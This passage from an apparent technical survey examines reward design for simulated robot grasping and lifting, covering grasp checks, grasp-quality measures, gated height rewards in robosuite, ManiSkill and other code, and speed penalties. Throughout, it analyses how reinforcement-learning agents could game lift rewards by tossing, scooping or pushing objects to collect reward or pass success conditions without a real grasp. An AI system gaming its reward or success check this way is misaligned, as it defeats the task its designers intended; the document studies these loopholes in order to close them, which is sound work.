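where G is the object's rotation away from the target orientation and d is its distance in metres from the target position. The weight on the whole lift term is 20. For an object in the right orientation with a target 10 cm straight up, d is about 8 cm at the changeover, so the reward jumps from 2 to 11. After weighting, that is a jump from 40 to 220 per step. Even an object far from its target earns at least 5 before weighting once it is above 2 cm. Most of the pay therefore depends on crossing a low threshold, and the thumb rule has to ensure that the hand is there when it happens.

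In 600 movement sequences, a simulated Adroit hand brought the object to within 5 cm of the target in 84.2% of them. It kept hold of the object throughout the movement in 77.6%, so about one successful grasp in thirteen didn't last. These figures measure the whole system. Bai and colleagues removed several of its components in turn, but not the thumb rule, so their results don't show how much the rule contributed.

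The rule misses any hold without the thumb, such as hooking a bucket's handle with four fingers or gripping a pen between the sides of two. It may also miss a hand that wraps around a bottle and presses with the middle segments of its fingers, because only the last segment of each finger counts.

### Measuring the quality of a grasp

The checks so far are binary. A designer can instead estimate from the contacts how well the grasp would resist a disturbance, and use that number as a dense reward. Koenig and colleagues use two kinds of measure, one based on the geometry of the contacts and one based on the forces the fingers are applying.

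The geometric measure for forces, ε_f, is the strength of the grasp in its weakest direction. The code approximates the friction cone at each contact by a few force vectors along the cone's edge, then forms the smallest convex shape that contains the tips of all the vectors. This shape describes the forces the grasp can exert on the object, and ε_f is the radius of the largest ball, centred on zero force, that fits inside it.

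Suppose two opposing contacts in a flat cross-section share a total of 1 N of normal force. At μ = 0.3, the four arrow tips form a rectangle with corners at (±1, ±0.3). Its nearest side is 0.3 from the centre, so ε_f is 0.3 N. At μ = 1, ε_f is 1 N. If both contacts are on top of the cube, all the arrows point downwards, so the shape doesn't contain zero and no ball fits. The measure therefore excludes same-face contacts that pass a two-pad check.

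A companion measure, ε_τ, applies the same construction to torques about the object's centre of mass. It is always zero for two point contacts in line with that centre, because neither contact can twist the object about the line joining them. Requiring a positive ε_τ would therefore reject every such two-finger pinch, though a third finger can make ε_τ positive.

Neither geometric measure depends on how hard the fingers are squeezing, so a feather-light touch in the right places scores as well as a firm grip. The force measure, δ_cur, addresses this. For each contact, it takes the additional sideways force that the contact could bear before slipping. It then averages these margins, giving more weight to contacts with larger forces:

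δ_cur = Σ|f_i|·s_i / Σ|f_i|,

where f_i is the force at contact i and s_i is its margin. For the 50 g cube at μ = 0.3 with 2 N per finger, friction can supply up to 0.6 N at each contact. Holding the cube up uses about 0.25 N of that, which leaves a margin of about 0.35 N.

While the cube is still on the table, friction at the fingers carries none of its weight and δ_cur is 0.6 N, which overstates how secure the grip will be after the lift. A variant, δ_task, adds the expected load to the current contact forces before computing the margins. With the cube's weight as the load, δ_task is already 0.35 N before the lift.

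The force measure also misses some bad contacts. If both pads press straight down on top of a cube with 2 N each, their margins are 0.6 N, as in a good pinch, so δ_cur is just as high. The geometric and force measures complement each other here, since ε_f detects contacts in the wrong places and the δ measures detect a weak squeeze.

### An experiment with four rewards

Koenig and colleagues tested whether this information helps a simulated three-fingered hand correct a badly placed grasp. The objects were cuboids, cylinders and spheres weighing 100 to 400 g. Each training episode started with the hand displaced by up to 5 cm and rotated by up to 10 degrees about each axis, with its fingers already closed until they touched something. The policy had 15 steps over five seconds to improve the grasp. A fixed program then raised the hand 15 cm in two seconds and held it there for two more. The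 policy could still adjust the wrist and fingers during the lift and hold.

They trained 40 models with each of four rewards:

| Reward | While improving the grasp | During lift and hold | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and force | ε_f + 5ε_τ + 0.5δ_task | ε_f + 5ε_τ + 0.5δ_cur | 0 |
| Geometry only | ε_f + 5ε_τ | ε_f + 5ε_τ | 0 |
| Force only | δ_task | δ_cur | 0 |
| Binary baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 if the object is still in the hand |

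Each model trained for 25,000 steps, or about 1,000 episodes, and then attempted 240 test grasps with the hand displaced by up to 7 cm and rotated by up to 14 degrees. The reward that combined geometry and force had the highest average success rate, 83.6%, and its lead over each of the other rewards was statistically significant. Its success rate was 95.4% for cuboids, 93.1% for cylinders and 62.3% for spheres, which may have been harder because they roll.

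Koenig and colleagues report that it beat the binary baseline by 42.9%, but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The gain is large in either case. The baseline succeeded in about 41% of tests if the figure is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative.

It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from contact information, because the baseline was sparse and the other three rewards were dense. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, whatever they measure, and the baseline was still improving slowly when training stopped. A dense reward without contact information, such as one based on the distance between fingers and object, would have been a fairer baseline. The comparison among the three contact rewards is better evidence, because all three were dense and the combination still did best.

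The experiment also provides little evidence about throwing. A fixed program performed the lift, and none of the rewards increased with height, so the policy had no incentive to throw the object. The results support using contact measures to learn a firmer grip, but they don't show whether such measures stop an agent from exploiting a lift reward.

A follow-up experiment kept the combined reward but gave the policy less contact information. Policies that received joint positions and the normal force at each contact did best. Those that received only joint positions did 6.6% worse, and those that received a simple touch signal for each part of the hand did 2.9% worse. These small losses support the earlier point that, at least in simulation, a reward can use contact forces that the policy does not receive.

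### What stricter tests cost

Every added requirement excludes some legitimate ways of holding an object. Bennewitz, Dengler and Menon note in their university lecture *Object Manipulation* that robots can also pick up objects by suction. A suction cup holds an object from one side, so it fails any test for opposing contacts. During training, the agent gets no credit for a sound hold that the check fails to recognise, and may abandon it. If the object only has to arrive undamaged, a check modelled on a pinch may be stricter than the task requires.

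Policies also rarely pass strict checks early in training, so a reward that depends on one can be as hard to learn from as a sparse reward. Designers often compensate by starting the hand close to the object. Koenig and colleagues closed the fingers before the policy took over. Bai and colleagues started with the thumb near its intended contact point and restricted the wrist to a small region around that pose. When they lifted the restriction, the hand successfully reproduced 37.5% of movements, down from 77.5%.

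Koenig and colleagues warn that simulated contact forces are known to be unstable, particularly in grasping, and may not always be physically meaningful. MotrixSim's *Grasp Contact Mechanics Benchmark*, a test of a physics simulator, checks whether the contact force changes gradually between time steps while a gripper holds an object.

If each finger's reading drops below the threshold at random on 5% of steps during a good hold, a check on both fingers passes on about 90% of steps. If the designer requires 20 passing steps in a row (one second at 20 steps per second), a good hold meets the requirement only about 13% of the time. Averaging the force over several physics steps reduces this problem, as does using two thresholds, for example starting to count a grasp at 0.5 N and ending it only when the force falls below 0.2 N.

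Force thresholds also depend on the object. The table gives the minimum normal force each finger must apply to hold an object at rest with a two-finger grip on its vertical sides.

| Object's mass | At μ = 0.3 | At μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 0.8 N | 0.25 N |
| 100 g | 1.6 N | 0.5 N |
| 200 g | 3.3 N | 1.0 N |
| 400 g | 6.5 N | 2.0 N |

No single force threshold suits all the objects in the three-fingered experiment, which weigh from 100 to 400 g. At μ = 0.3, a threshold of 1.6 N would pass a two-finger grip that can carry only a quarter of the heaviest object's weight. A threshold of 6.5 N would make the fingers squeeze the lightest object four times as hard as necessary, which could crush a real object.

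In simulation, a designer can compute the threshold for each object as mg/(2μ), with a safety factor for acceleration. A designer can also measure the load directly, as MotrixSim does by comparing the total vertical friction force from the fingers with the object's weight during a steady hold. A check could require the friction force to be at least, say, 80% of the weight.

Such a check automatically scales with the object's mass, but it rejects a firm grip on an object still on the table, because the table carries the weight. It also rejects a grip while the arm accelerates downwards at more than about 2 m/s², because the fingers then carry less than 80% of the weight. If the code counts all vertical force from the fingers instead of only friction on the object's sides, an object resting on top of the fingers also passes, so the designer still needs a test for opposing contacts.

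## What changes when height pays only during a grasp?

A designer can use a grasp check in two ways. One is to add a bonus while the check passes and keep a separate height term. The other is to multiply the height term by the result of the check, so that height earns nothing unless the robot is holding the object. The second version is a gated reward. Let G be 1 when the check passes and 0 when it fails, let h be the object's height, and let w_g and w_h be the weights:

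- Added: w_g·G + w_h·h
- Gated: w_g·G + w_h·G·h

The two formulas give the same reward whenever the check passes. They differ by w_h·h when the object is in the air and the check fails, for example during a toss.

### Bonus and gate in robosuite

When the grasp bonus is added to the height reward, the weights must both discourage throwing and encourage lifting. An object at height h₁ without a grasp earns more than a grasped object at height h₂ if w_h(h₁ − h₂) is greater than w_g, so a large bonus makes throwing unattractive. *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* (2023) includes a reward function, written by a language model, that gives 5 for contact between gripper and object and 2 per metre of height. A thrown object would have to be 2.5 m higher than a held one to make up for the lost contact bonus. But raising the object by 10 cm adds only 0.2, so an agent that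 is already touching it gains little by lifting. With a small bonus, height earns almost as much without a grasp as with one. A gate removes this trade-off, since height without a grasp earns zero under any weights.

Robosuite contains both designs. Its Lift task adds up the parts described earlier for reaching (up to 1), grasping (0.25) and lifting (1). In NutAssembly, where the arm places nuts on pegs, the lifting part is nonzero only if the gripper is grasping a nut, and the agent receives the largest part instead of the sum. Once the nut is lifted, a further part gives 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how close the nut is to its peg. The table assumes that Lift's test for a lifted cube uses only height, and that NutAssembly counts a nut as lifted only while the gripper is grasping it.

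| State of the object | Lift | NutAssembly |
|---|---|---|
| On the table, hand close, no grasp | up to 1 | up to 0.1 |
| On the table, grasped | up to 1.25 | 0.35 |
| In the air, hand close, no grasp | up to 2 | up to 0.1 |
| In the air, grasped | up to 2.25 | 0.35 to 0.7 |

In Lift, an ungrasped cube in the air can earn the robot 89% of the reward for a grasped one. An ungrasped nut in the air earns it at most 0.1, a seventh of the 0.7 possible with a grasp.

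The difference matters most for objects that stay up. A tossed cube soon falls, so even the added version favours a steady grasp over a whole episode, but a scooped cube doesn't fall. Suppose the arm has scooped the cube onto its hand in a 200-step episode of Lift, and that putting it down and grasping it properly would take 40 steps. The arm would lose the lift reward of 1 on each of those steps, then gain an extra 0.25 per step from the grasp. It would need all 160 remaining steps to make up the loss. An agent could still learn to grasp from the start of the next episode, but the gain would be small.

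### PickCube, line by line

ManiSkill's PickCube task asks an arm to grasp a cube and bring it to a goal point up to 30 cm above the cube's resting height. The reward function in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* has no separate height term. It rewards the cube's closeness to the goal, so the cube has to rise when the goal is well above the table.

The function starts with a reach term, 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres between the cube and the point midway between the fingertips. It then adds 1 if the grasp check passes. The third term is 1 − tanh(5g), where g is the cube's distance from the goal, and it counts only if the grasp check passes. A fourth term rewards a still arm, but only when the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal. It equals 1 − tanh(5s), where s is the overall speed of the arm's joints.

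Suppose the cube is 10 cm from the goal. In one case the gripper is holding it, and in the other the cube is flying freely, 10 cm from the gripper.

| Term | Held | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Grasp | 1.00 | 0 |
| Closeness to goal, gated | 0.54 | 0 |
| Still arm | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.54 | 0.54 |

A cube lying on the table 10 cm from the gripper also gives a reward of 0.54, so the flight adds nothing. Without the gate, if the cube started 20 cm from the goal, the goal term would rise from 0.24 on the table to 0.54 at the closer point of the flight, raising the total from 0.78 to 1.08. An agent that had not yet learned to grasp could then increase its reward by hitting the cube towards the goal. With the gate, hitting the cube away from the hand only lowers the reach term.

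The goal term also helps the robot learn to grasp, because it is positive even while the cube is on the table. If the goal is 20 cm away, closing the fingers correctly immediately raises the reward by 1.24, with 1 from the grasp term and 0.24 from the goal term. A gated term that measured height above the table would add nothing at that moment.

### The success branch

In its last step, the function replaces the total with 5 if the episode meets the success condition. ManiSkill defines success as the cube being within 2.5 cm of the goal while the arm's joints move at less than 0.2 radians per second. The condition doesn't test the cube's speed. It also leaves out the grasp check, which the code computes in the same place, so the robot needs a grasp to be rewarded for moving the cube toward the goal but not to receive the 5.

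A toss could exploit this in principle. A cube thrown straight up through the goal stays within the tolerance longest if it peaks 2.5 cm above the goal's centre. It then spends 0.20 s inside, or about four steps at 20 steps per second, for a total reward of about 20. However, the arm must be almost still by the time the cube enters the tolerance. That happens 0.06 s after launch for a goal 10 cm up, which gives the arm about one step to brake, compared with about three for a goal 30 cm up.

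Even a perfect toss is a poor strategy for an agent that can grasp. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and an arm that brings the cube to the goal by step 20 and keeps it there earns 150 over the remaining 30. An agent that only hovers near the cube earns at most 1 per step, so it would gain about 16 more from the toss than from hovering for the same four steps. But it would have to hit a small target and stop its arm in time, which will rarely happen through random exploration.

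Pushing and scooping are more practical. The code draws the goal's height uniformly from 0 to 30 cm above the cube's resting position, so about one goal in twelve is less than 2.5 cm up. The arm can reach these goals by sliding the cube along the table. It can also carry the cube to a higher goal on top of its hand. In both cases the agent gets nothing from the goal term on the way, because the grasp check fails, but it gets a reward of 5 at every step once the cube has arrived and the arm has stopped.

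The missing test matters more for evaluation than for training. If a researcher counts an episode as solved when the condition holds at any step, one lucky pass through the goal counts as success, and so does pushing the object to a low goal.

If the episode ended at success, the arm would also earn more by holding the cube just outside the tolerance until time ran out. It receives about 2.87 per step there, so after two steps it has more than the single reward of 5. The branch works as intended only if the episode continues and the agent receives 5 at every step, or if the final bonus exceeds everything the agent could earn by waiting, as it does in Gudimella and colleagues' design.

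The obvious fix is to include the grasp check in the success condition. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.digital_twins.so100_arm.grasp_cube* does this for a small low-cost arm, requiring the cube to be at least 1 mm off the table, the grasp check to pass, and the arm to have returned to a rest pose. Apart from the reaching term, the dense reward has no term for the cube's height or position. It multiplies a reward for approaching the rest pose by the grasp check, so the arm lifts the cube by carrying it to that pose. *HANDFUL* (2026), which trains robot hands to grasp one object and then do a second task, likewise counts a lift as successful only if the block is within 3 cm of the goal and the hand is grasping it.

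Rewarding height only during a grasp doesn't suit tasks that end with the robot letting go. For example, robosuite gives the full reward for a nut on its peg whether or not the gripper still holds it. For a pick-and-place task, *FOCUS* (Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar, 2026) records whether the arm has carried the block while grasping it, and gives a release bonus only if it has. Code that does this must clear the record at the start of each episode, or a carry in one episode will unlock the bonus in the next.

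### Distance as a gate

Some designers give the height reward only when the hand is close to the object. The lift reward in MotrixLab requires the cube to be above 4 cm and the hand to be within 5 cm of it. If the hand stops at the moment of impact, a cube launched at 2 m/s is out of range after about 0.03 s, so a hard throw earns almost nothing. But a hand underneath the cube or a finger wedging it against a wall stays in range, and can still earn the reward without a grasp.

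The height threshold also has to be above the cube's resting height. MotrixLab's documentation gives the cube's starting height as 5 cm, which is above the threshold. If the cube rests at that height, the arm can earn the lift reward of 30 just by moving close. If the simulator drops the cube from there to a lower resting position, the problem lasts only for the first moments of an episode.

*ETac* (2026), which trains a simulated hand to grasp without vision, uses two distances. The hand must be close to the object, and the sum of the fingertips' distances from it must be below a second threshold. The lifting reward is then

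ω(f_z − 2Δh),

where ω is a weight, f_z is the force on the base of the hand along the lifting direction, and Δh is how far the object still has to rise. This term can be negative. With the object 20 cm below its target, f_z must exceed 0.4 in the reward's units before the term pays anything, and until then the agent loses reward by bringing its fingers close enough to open the gate. Any positive reward for proximity may cover the loss, but a gated term that is never negative avoids the question.

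For large objects, checking one hand's distance isn't enough. *TeamHOI* (Lionar and Lee, 2026) trains teams of simulated humanoids to carry a table. Each hand gets a contact score that falls from 1 at the table's edge to 0 at 6 cm away, and the contact reward is the lower of the two scores. If the left hand is 1 cm away and the right hand is 5 cm away, the scores are 0.83 and 0.17, and the reward is 0.17. An average would give 0.5, and the humanoid would gain less by moving its second hand closer.

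The lower score is a separate reward, however, and the lift reward does not depend on it. For the lift reward, Lionar and Lee check each hand separately. A hand within 4 cm of the edge earns exp(−5e), where e is the vertical distance in metres between its contact point and the target height of 94 cm. The code averages the two hands' results, so one hand in place can earn half the lift reward. Only the reward for moving the table to its destination requires both hands of every humanoid. Scoring the hands separately gives the team partial credit while it learns, but it also rewards some one-handed lifts.

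### Height without a gate

Grigorov and colleagues publish an ungated design too. *FOCUS* is a method for training robots that see through cameras, and its appendix prints the rewards for five tasks. For Lift-Cube, the reward adds up these terms:

- Reaching has a weight of 10.
- Closing the gripper within 7 cm of the cube has a weight of 8.
- Raising the cube above 4 cm has a weight of 15.
- A smoother height term has a weight of 5 and can pay up to 1.5 times that.
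- Two terms for closeness to a goal, with weights of 16 and 10, start once the cube is above 4 cm.

None of the height or goal terms in the Lift-Cube reward requires a grasp. When the cube is 12 cm high and 10 cm from its goal, the total reward is about 53 per step if the cube is in a closed gripper and about 39, or 73% as much, if it is in flight 10 cm from the gripper. The corresponding share in PickCube is 21%. With the cube on the table and the gripper 10 cm away, the Lift-Cube reward is only about 6, so almost any way of getting the cube into the air earns a high reward while the cube stays up.

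The closing term encourages a grasp because an agent near the cube earns more with its fingers closed, and sooner or later they will close around the cube. But the agent also earns this reward when its fingers close on nothing, so the term doesn't stop it from earning the height reward without a grasp.

Their pick-and-place reward instead multiplies the lift term by a grasp check. The lift term grows from zero to its full value of 2 as the block rises from 1.5 to 3 cm above the target block's level, so the agent receives partial reward before the block reaches the full height.

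### What the agent loses before its first grasp

A gated height term is zero for every attempt that fails the grasp check. If the cube hops 1 cm in one such attempt and 5 cm in the next, the term is the same for both, so the algorithm can't use it to favor the higher hop.

The earlier illustration assumed 16,700 random episodes, of which 1,670 contained a collision and one or two contained a lift. An ungated height term gives different rewards to many of those collisions, while a gated one responds to only one or two episodes. Much of the information lost through gating would have taught the agent to hit the cube, but some could have been useful. For example, the fingers might pinch the cube weakly, raise it a little and drop it, and the check might be too strict to count the pinch.

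*See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* rewards height, up to a cap, whether or not the hand is grasping the object. It adds separate rewards for contact on the inner surfaces of the hand and for keeping the object near a goal. Leaving out the grasp check is reasonable if the hand starts close to the object and rarely hits it hard, because the height term then mostly rewards clumsy grasps.

### Restoring the learning signal

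The simplest remedy is to leave the reach term outside the gate, as PickCube does. *TMA* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a humanoid robot that opens doors with round knobs. Its gate multiplies the rewards for turning the knob and opening the door, but it leaves the reach reward ungated to encourage the robot to make contact.

A grasp bonus rewards the next step, closing the fingers around the cube. In the illustration, one random episode in a thousand gets that far, so the bonus would make about 17 episodes informative instead of one or two. A reach term would raise the number further by keeping the hand near the cube. However, an agent can collect the grasp bonus without lifting anything, a loophole discussed in a later section.

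The bonus should also continue after the check passes. In the pick-and-place reward by Grigorov and colleagues, the agent gets up to 2 for closing its fingers near the block, but only while the grasp check fails. With the fingers 60% closed around a block on the table, this term is 1.2. When the check passes, the agent loses that 1.2, and the lift term doesn't make up for it until the block is 2.4 cm up, so grasping briefly lowers the reward. A second version of the function in the same appendix avoids this dip by continuing to reward closed fingers after the grasp.

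#### Gates that open gradually

A soft gate takes values between 0 and 1. In *LUCID* (2026), which trains robot hands to follow movements from human videos, one gate rises from 0.05 to 1 as the total contact force goes from 1 to 2 N. The agent always receives at least a twentieth of the gated reward, so better attempts can still receive more reward than worse ones before it can grip. However, unheld objects also produce a small reward. If such a gate multiplied a plain height term, a toss averaging 14 cm above the table would give as much reward per step as holding the object at 0.7 cm.

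Chen and colleagues open the gate in steps rather than gradually. Contact by the thumb and at least two other fingers opens it fully, contact by the thumb and one finger opens it partly, and anything less leaves it shut. In *SkillS* (2022), which trains arms by combining simpler skills, the gate is the average of a finger-closure score and a grasp sensor's yes-or-no reading. It multiplies a reward for the arm's height, which reaches its maximum at 18 cm. Because a gripper closed on nothing still scores half on the gate, an arm can earn half the reward by raising an empty gripper to that height. Throwing the object earns nothing extra because the formula doesn't include the object's height.

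Several soft gates in a row can weaken the reward signal again. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) trains a spacecraft with robot arms to catch and steady a tumbling object. The reward for steadying it depends on well-centred contact, which depends on the arms following the target, which depends on the spacecraft being close. This is meant to avoid rewarding the spacecraft for nudging the target with the tip of an arm. But if three gates are multiplied together and each is half open, only an eighth of the final reward remains.

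A time limit can stop an agent from getting stuck at a gate. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), a policy controlling three fingers moves from reaching to lifting once all three touch the object, or after 1.6 s if at least two do. The lift reward then replaces the reach reward. Because the lift reward depends on the palm's upward speed, a separate reward for each finger in contact has to keep the hand on the object.

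#### Starting with the object in the hand

If an episode begins with the cube already between the fingers, height earns reward from the first step. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, train a simulated Panda arm in robosuite this way, with separate policies for reaching, grasping and lifting. Once the grasping policy succeeds in at least 95% of test episodes at three evaluations in a row, they run it 500 times and save the full simulator state at each success. Training for the lift starts from these saved states, and the target height increases from 3 to 5 to 10 cm.

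The lift reward gives 500 per metre of new height while the cube touches a finger pad. Contact with one pad is weak evidence of a grasp, but the cube starts in a real grasp and the code keeps the gripper closed during the lift. An arm can't learn to grasp this way, so Nouri and colleagues need the earlier policies and a scripted routine that closes the fingers and makes the first small lift. An alternative is to start only some episodes with the object already grasped and train one policy on all of them, so that it practises both grasping and lifting.

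"New height" means height above the highest point the cube has reached in that episode. Nouri and colleagues adopted this rule because an earlier reward for absolute height led the agent to hover at an intermediate height and collect reward at each step without finishing the task. A grasp check alone wouldn't stop that if the arm was holding the cube.

When only new height is rewarded and there is no grasp check, the agent earns the same for throwing the cube to 10 cm as for carrying it there, because time spent at that height no longer counts. With the check, height gained in flight earns nothing but still raises the maximum that later lifts must exceed. After a toss that peaks at 20 cm, a proper lift to 10 cm earns no height reward for the rest of the episode. An agent that throws the cube, even by accident while learning to lift, therefore loses reward it could have earned later.

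### Does gating improve training?

No published ablation appears to compare gated with ungated height on the same task with everything else unchanged. In the closest comparison, Nouri and colleagues report that their three-policy system needed fewer training steps and varied less between runs than a single policy that received an ungated reward for new height. But they point out that the rewards were not matched, and the systems also differed in the allowed actions, the scripted parts and the handling of stored experience, so the gate's share of the improvement is unknown.

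*FOCUS* offers a weaker comparison, between different tasks. When policies trained on exact simulator states, both runs on the gated pick-and-place task reached 50% success, but only one of two runs on the ungated lifting task did. With the full *FOCUS* method, both runs on each task reached 50% after a similar amount of training. Two runs per task are too few to rank the rewards, and the tasks differ in other ways. Still, the results show that an agent can learn with a hard gate when other reward terms guide it to the object.

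*Reaching, Grasping and Re-grasping* (2020) removes reward terms one at a time for a robot hand. Without the contact reward, the hand moved close to the object and caged it with its fingers but didn't grip it. This supports rewarding contact in some form, but the experiment tested contact as a bonus and didn't show whether the same signal would have worked better as a gate on the height reward.

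## What do speed penalties and hold-still requirements add?

A thrown object, unlike a held one, leaves the hand fast, slows to a stop at the top of its flight and usually lands within a second. A designer can use this difference by subtracting a penalty for speed at every step, or by counting an episode as solved only if the object stays still in the air. In their simplest forms, both can be computed from the object's motion alone, so they can support a grasp check or partly replace one.

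### When does a speed penalty make tossing unprofitable?

Suppose the reward is the object's height minus w times the square of its speed. A block launched straight up at speed v has speed |v − gt| after t seconds. Over the whole flight:

- The height term earns 2v³/(3g²), as calculated earlier.
- The penalty costs w × 2v³/(3g).
- The toss therefore earns more than it costs only if w is less than 1/g.

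The launch speed cancels out, so any speed-penalty weight w above 1/g, or about 0.10 in SI units, makes every toss lose reward. If the height term has its own weight w_h, the threshold becomes w_h/g.

A penalty proportional to the speed itself is weaker. Over a whole toss, it is proportional to the distance the block travels up and down, which is v²/g for launch speed v. The total penalty therefore grows with the square of the launch speed, while the height reward grows with its cube, so tosses faster than 1.5gw still earn a net positive reward. The table uses w = 0.15 for both penalties and counts 1 cm of height for one second as 1 unit.

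| Launch speed | Height reward | Net with linear penalty | Net with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 2 m/s | 5.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 m/s | 18.7 | +4.9 | −8.8 |
| 5 m/s | 86.6 | +48.4 | −40.8 |

These results assume no discounting and no bounce, and they ignore the launch itself. Without these assumptions, tossing mostly becomes less rewarding. Each bounce acts as a smaller toss that also loses reward, and the block incurs the speed penalty while the hand accelerates it. Sideways motion adds to the penalty without adding height. A block released from a raised hand is an exception because it earns extra height reward throughout its flight.

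Many lift rewards instead give a fixed reward R for each step the object is above a height h. A toss has the highest ratio of reward to penalty when its launch speed is √(3gh), and the penalty weight must exceed about 0.58R/(gh) for the penalty to outweigh the reward on that toss. For R = 1 and h = 4 cm, the weight must exceed about 1.5. The ungated reward by Grigorov and colleagues gives 15 for a cube above 4 cm, so that term alone would need a weight of about 22.

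A speed penalty does little to discourage throwing when success earns a large bonus and ends the episode. In SAPIEN's tutorial, a toss at 1.16 m/s reliably earns the bonus of 100. The toss lasts little longer than one action, so with a penalty weight of w = 1, it would lose at most about 2 points.

A grasping arm is penalized too, because the object moves with it. Raising an object by H at a steady speed u adds wuH in penalties, and the time it takes reduces the height reward by H²/(2u). The total loss is smallest at u = √(H/(2w)). For a 10 cm lift at w = 1/g, that is 0.7 m/s, so a penalty just above the limit still allows a brisk lift. At ten times that weight, the best speed falls to 0.22 m/s.

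### Penalties on the object and penalties on the arm

In *D-Grasp*, Christen, Kocabas and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated human hand to grasp objects from a single example pose. Their reward penalizes the squared linear and angular velocities of the hand and the object. The weights appear to be 0.5 for the hand and 1.0 for the object, but the overall strength of the penalty is less clear because the list of weights omits a factor that multiplies both. The grasping reward has no height term, so the penalty mainly discourages the hand from knocking the object about.

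The later *ArtiGrasp* (2023), which trains two hands to grasp and open hinged objects, also penalises hand and object velocities. *GraspXL* (Zhang, Christen and colleagues, 2024) subtracts w_h‖u_h‖² + w_o‖u_o‖² from the reward, where u_h and u_o are the velocities of the hand and the object. *ConGraspXL* (2026) has a similar reward structure, with a term that penalises extreme motions.

When a penalty adds the squares of linear and angular speed, the choice of units affects how much each one counts. A block that flies at 1 m/s and spins at 5 rad/s adds 1 to the sum from its flight and 25 from its spin, so the penalty depends mostly on rotation unless the designer gives the two parts different weights.

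In *Whole-Body Dexterity*, Mc Gartoll, Dang and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot to move objects around its body with its arms and torso. They use two penalties on the object's speed. The first applies only when the robot has lost the required arm contact or dropped the object. The second applies whenever the object exceeds a speed limit, and it adds the squared excess spin, weighted by 0.02.

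*HANDFUL* penalises the arm's motion instead. The penalty is the length of the joint-velocity vector, with a weight of 1.5 while the robot learns to grasp and 0.05 to 0.1 in pushing, pressing and twisting tasks. The grasping reward has no term for the object's speed.

| Penalty | When it applies | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Christen and colleagues, hand and object | always | 0.5 × squared hand speed + 1.0 × squared object speed, times an overall factor |
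| Mc Gartoll and colleagues, unsupported object | contact lost, speed v above 0.05 m/s | (v − 0.05)² |
| Mc Gartoll and colleagues, speed cap | v above 0.35 m/s | 0.5(v − 0.35)², plus a term for fast spin |
| *HANDFUL*, arm joints | always | 1.5 × joint speed |

The first penalty Mc Gartoll and colleagues use combines a speed penalty with a contact check. A robot holding the object can move it at up to 0.35 m/s without incurring either penalty. If it tosses the object at 2 m/s, the flight lasts about 20 steps at their rate of 50 per second. The robot then loses about 33 points, assuming the penalty starts as soon as contact ends, which is more than the 20-point bonus for completing a movement. It also stops earning the reward for progress towards the goal once it loses the object.

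An arm penalty deters throwing less directly, because the arm moves fast only during the swing and the object can stay in the air afterwards. *HANDFUL*'s version also depends on how far the joints move rather than how fast. At 20 steps per second, moving them through 0.75 radians loses 22.5 points whether it takes a quarter of a second or five seconds. If the swing launches a block at 2 m/s towards a goal 20 cm above it, the lift term gains about 150 points over the flight, because it has a weight of 40 and no grasp condition. But the terms for keeping the hand near the block fall by up to 12 points per step, which probably discourages the toss more than the arm penalty does.

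A penalty on the square of the arm's speed would be larger for a fast swing than for a slow one, but a light block can still leave the hand faster than the hand was moving. Limiting arm speed is still useful on a real robot because it reduces wear and the force of collisions.

The designer can also penalize the object's speed relative to the hand. A held object barely moves relative to the hand, even when the arm moves quickly, while a tossed object usually separates from it. Christen and colleagues evaluate grasps with a related measure, the average displacement between object and wrist in millimetres per second. A penalty on relative speed would also discourage the hand from approaching an object on the table, so the code should apply it only after the object has left the table.

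### How a penalty can teach the hand to stay away

Early in training, most contacts move the object without producing a grasp. If every movement reduces the reward, the easiest way for the robot to increase it is to stop touching the object.

The earlier illustration had one collision in every ten episodes and one lift in every 10,000, or 1,000 collisions per lift. Suppose each collision sends a cube sliding at 0.5 m/s over a surface with μ = 0.3. The cube stops after about 4 cm, and at w = 1/g the penalty is 0.0014. The penalties for a thousand such collisions total 1.4, while holding the cube at 10 cm for five seconds gives a reward of 0.5. Even with the smallest weight that deters tossing, contact lowers the return on average until the agent grasps much more often than chance. A reach reward makes the problem worse, because the agent can collect most of it by hovering the hand a centimetre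 from the cube.

No published experiment appears to vary an object-speed penalty by itself and count how often the hand makes contact. In the closest test, Christen and colleagues removed the contact reward from *D-Grasp* but kept the speed penalty. The hand then made 2% of the intended contacts and never held the object long enough to succeed. With the full reward, it made 43% of the contacts and succeeded in 89% of cases. The hand may have learned to avoid contact because of the speed penalty. It is equally possible that the reward terms for finger position and pose were not precise enough to make the fingers close.

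The contact reward is one remedy, since it rewards the robot for touching the object, which the speed penalty makes risky. Another is to ignore slow movements, as Mc Gartoll and colleagues do below 5 cm/s. In an ordinary lifting task, the penalty could also apply only once the object is off the table, so that the robot isn't penalized for sliding it.

Zhang and colleagues begin training with objects that cannot move. Because a fixed object has no speed, the fingers can explore its surface without triggering the speed penalty. They then let the objects move and give the grasp reward more weight. They say they use two stages because contact can shift an object before the hand has a stable grasp, which makes learning harder. The trained system grasped 82.2% of more than 500,000 unseen objects, but this figure measures the whole method, not the penalty or the training order alone.

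A designer can also change the penalty's weight during training. *Catch It All!* (2026), which trains a robot hand to catch flying objects, changes both penalties and rewards as training progresses. For lifting, the weight could stay near zero until the agent starts to grasp successfully, but the agent could learn to throw before the penalty becomes strong enough to stop it.

*Dynamic Handover* (2023) reports the opposite problem in a task where one robot hand must throw a ball to another. A linear-velocity reward encourages the thrower to let go, and without it, training often settled on a policy that kept hold of the ball. The paper gives no failure rate, but the result suggests that a speed term can determine whether a hand learns to hold or release, at least when the rest of the reward does little to favor either.

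### A single still moment

The success condition can also include a speed limit. PickCube limits the speed of the arm's joints at a single step. A toss can still pass even if the limit is on the object's own speed, because an object thrown straight up stops for an instant at the top.

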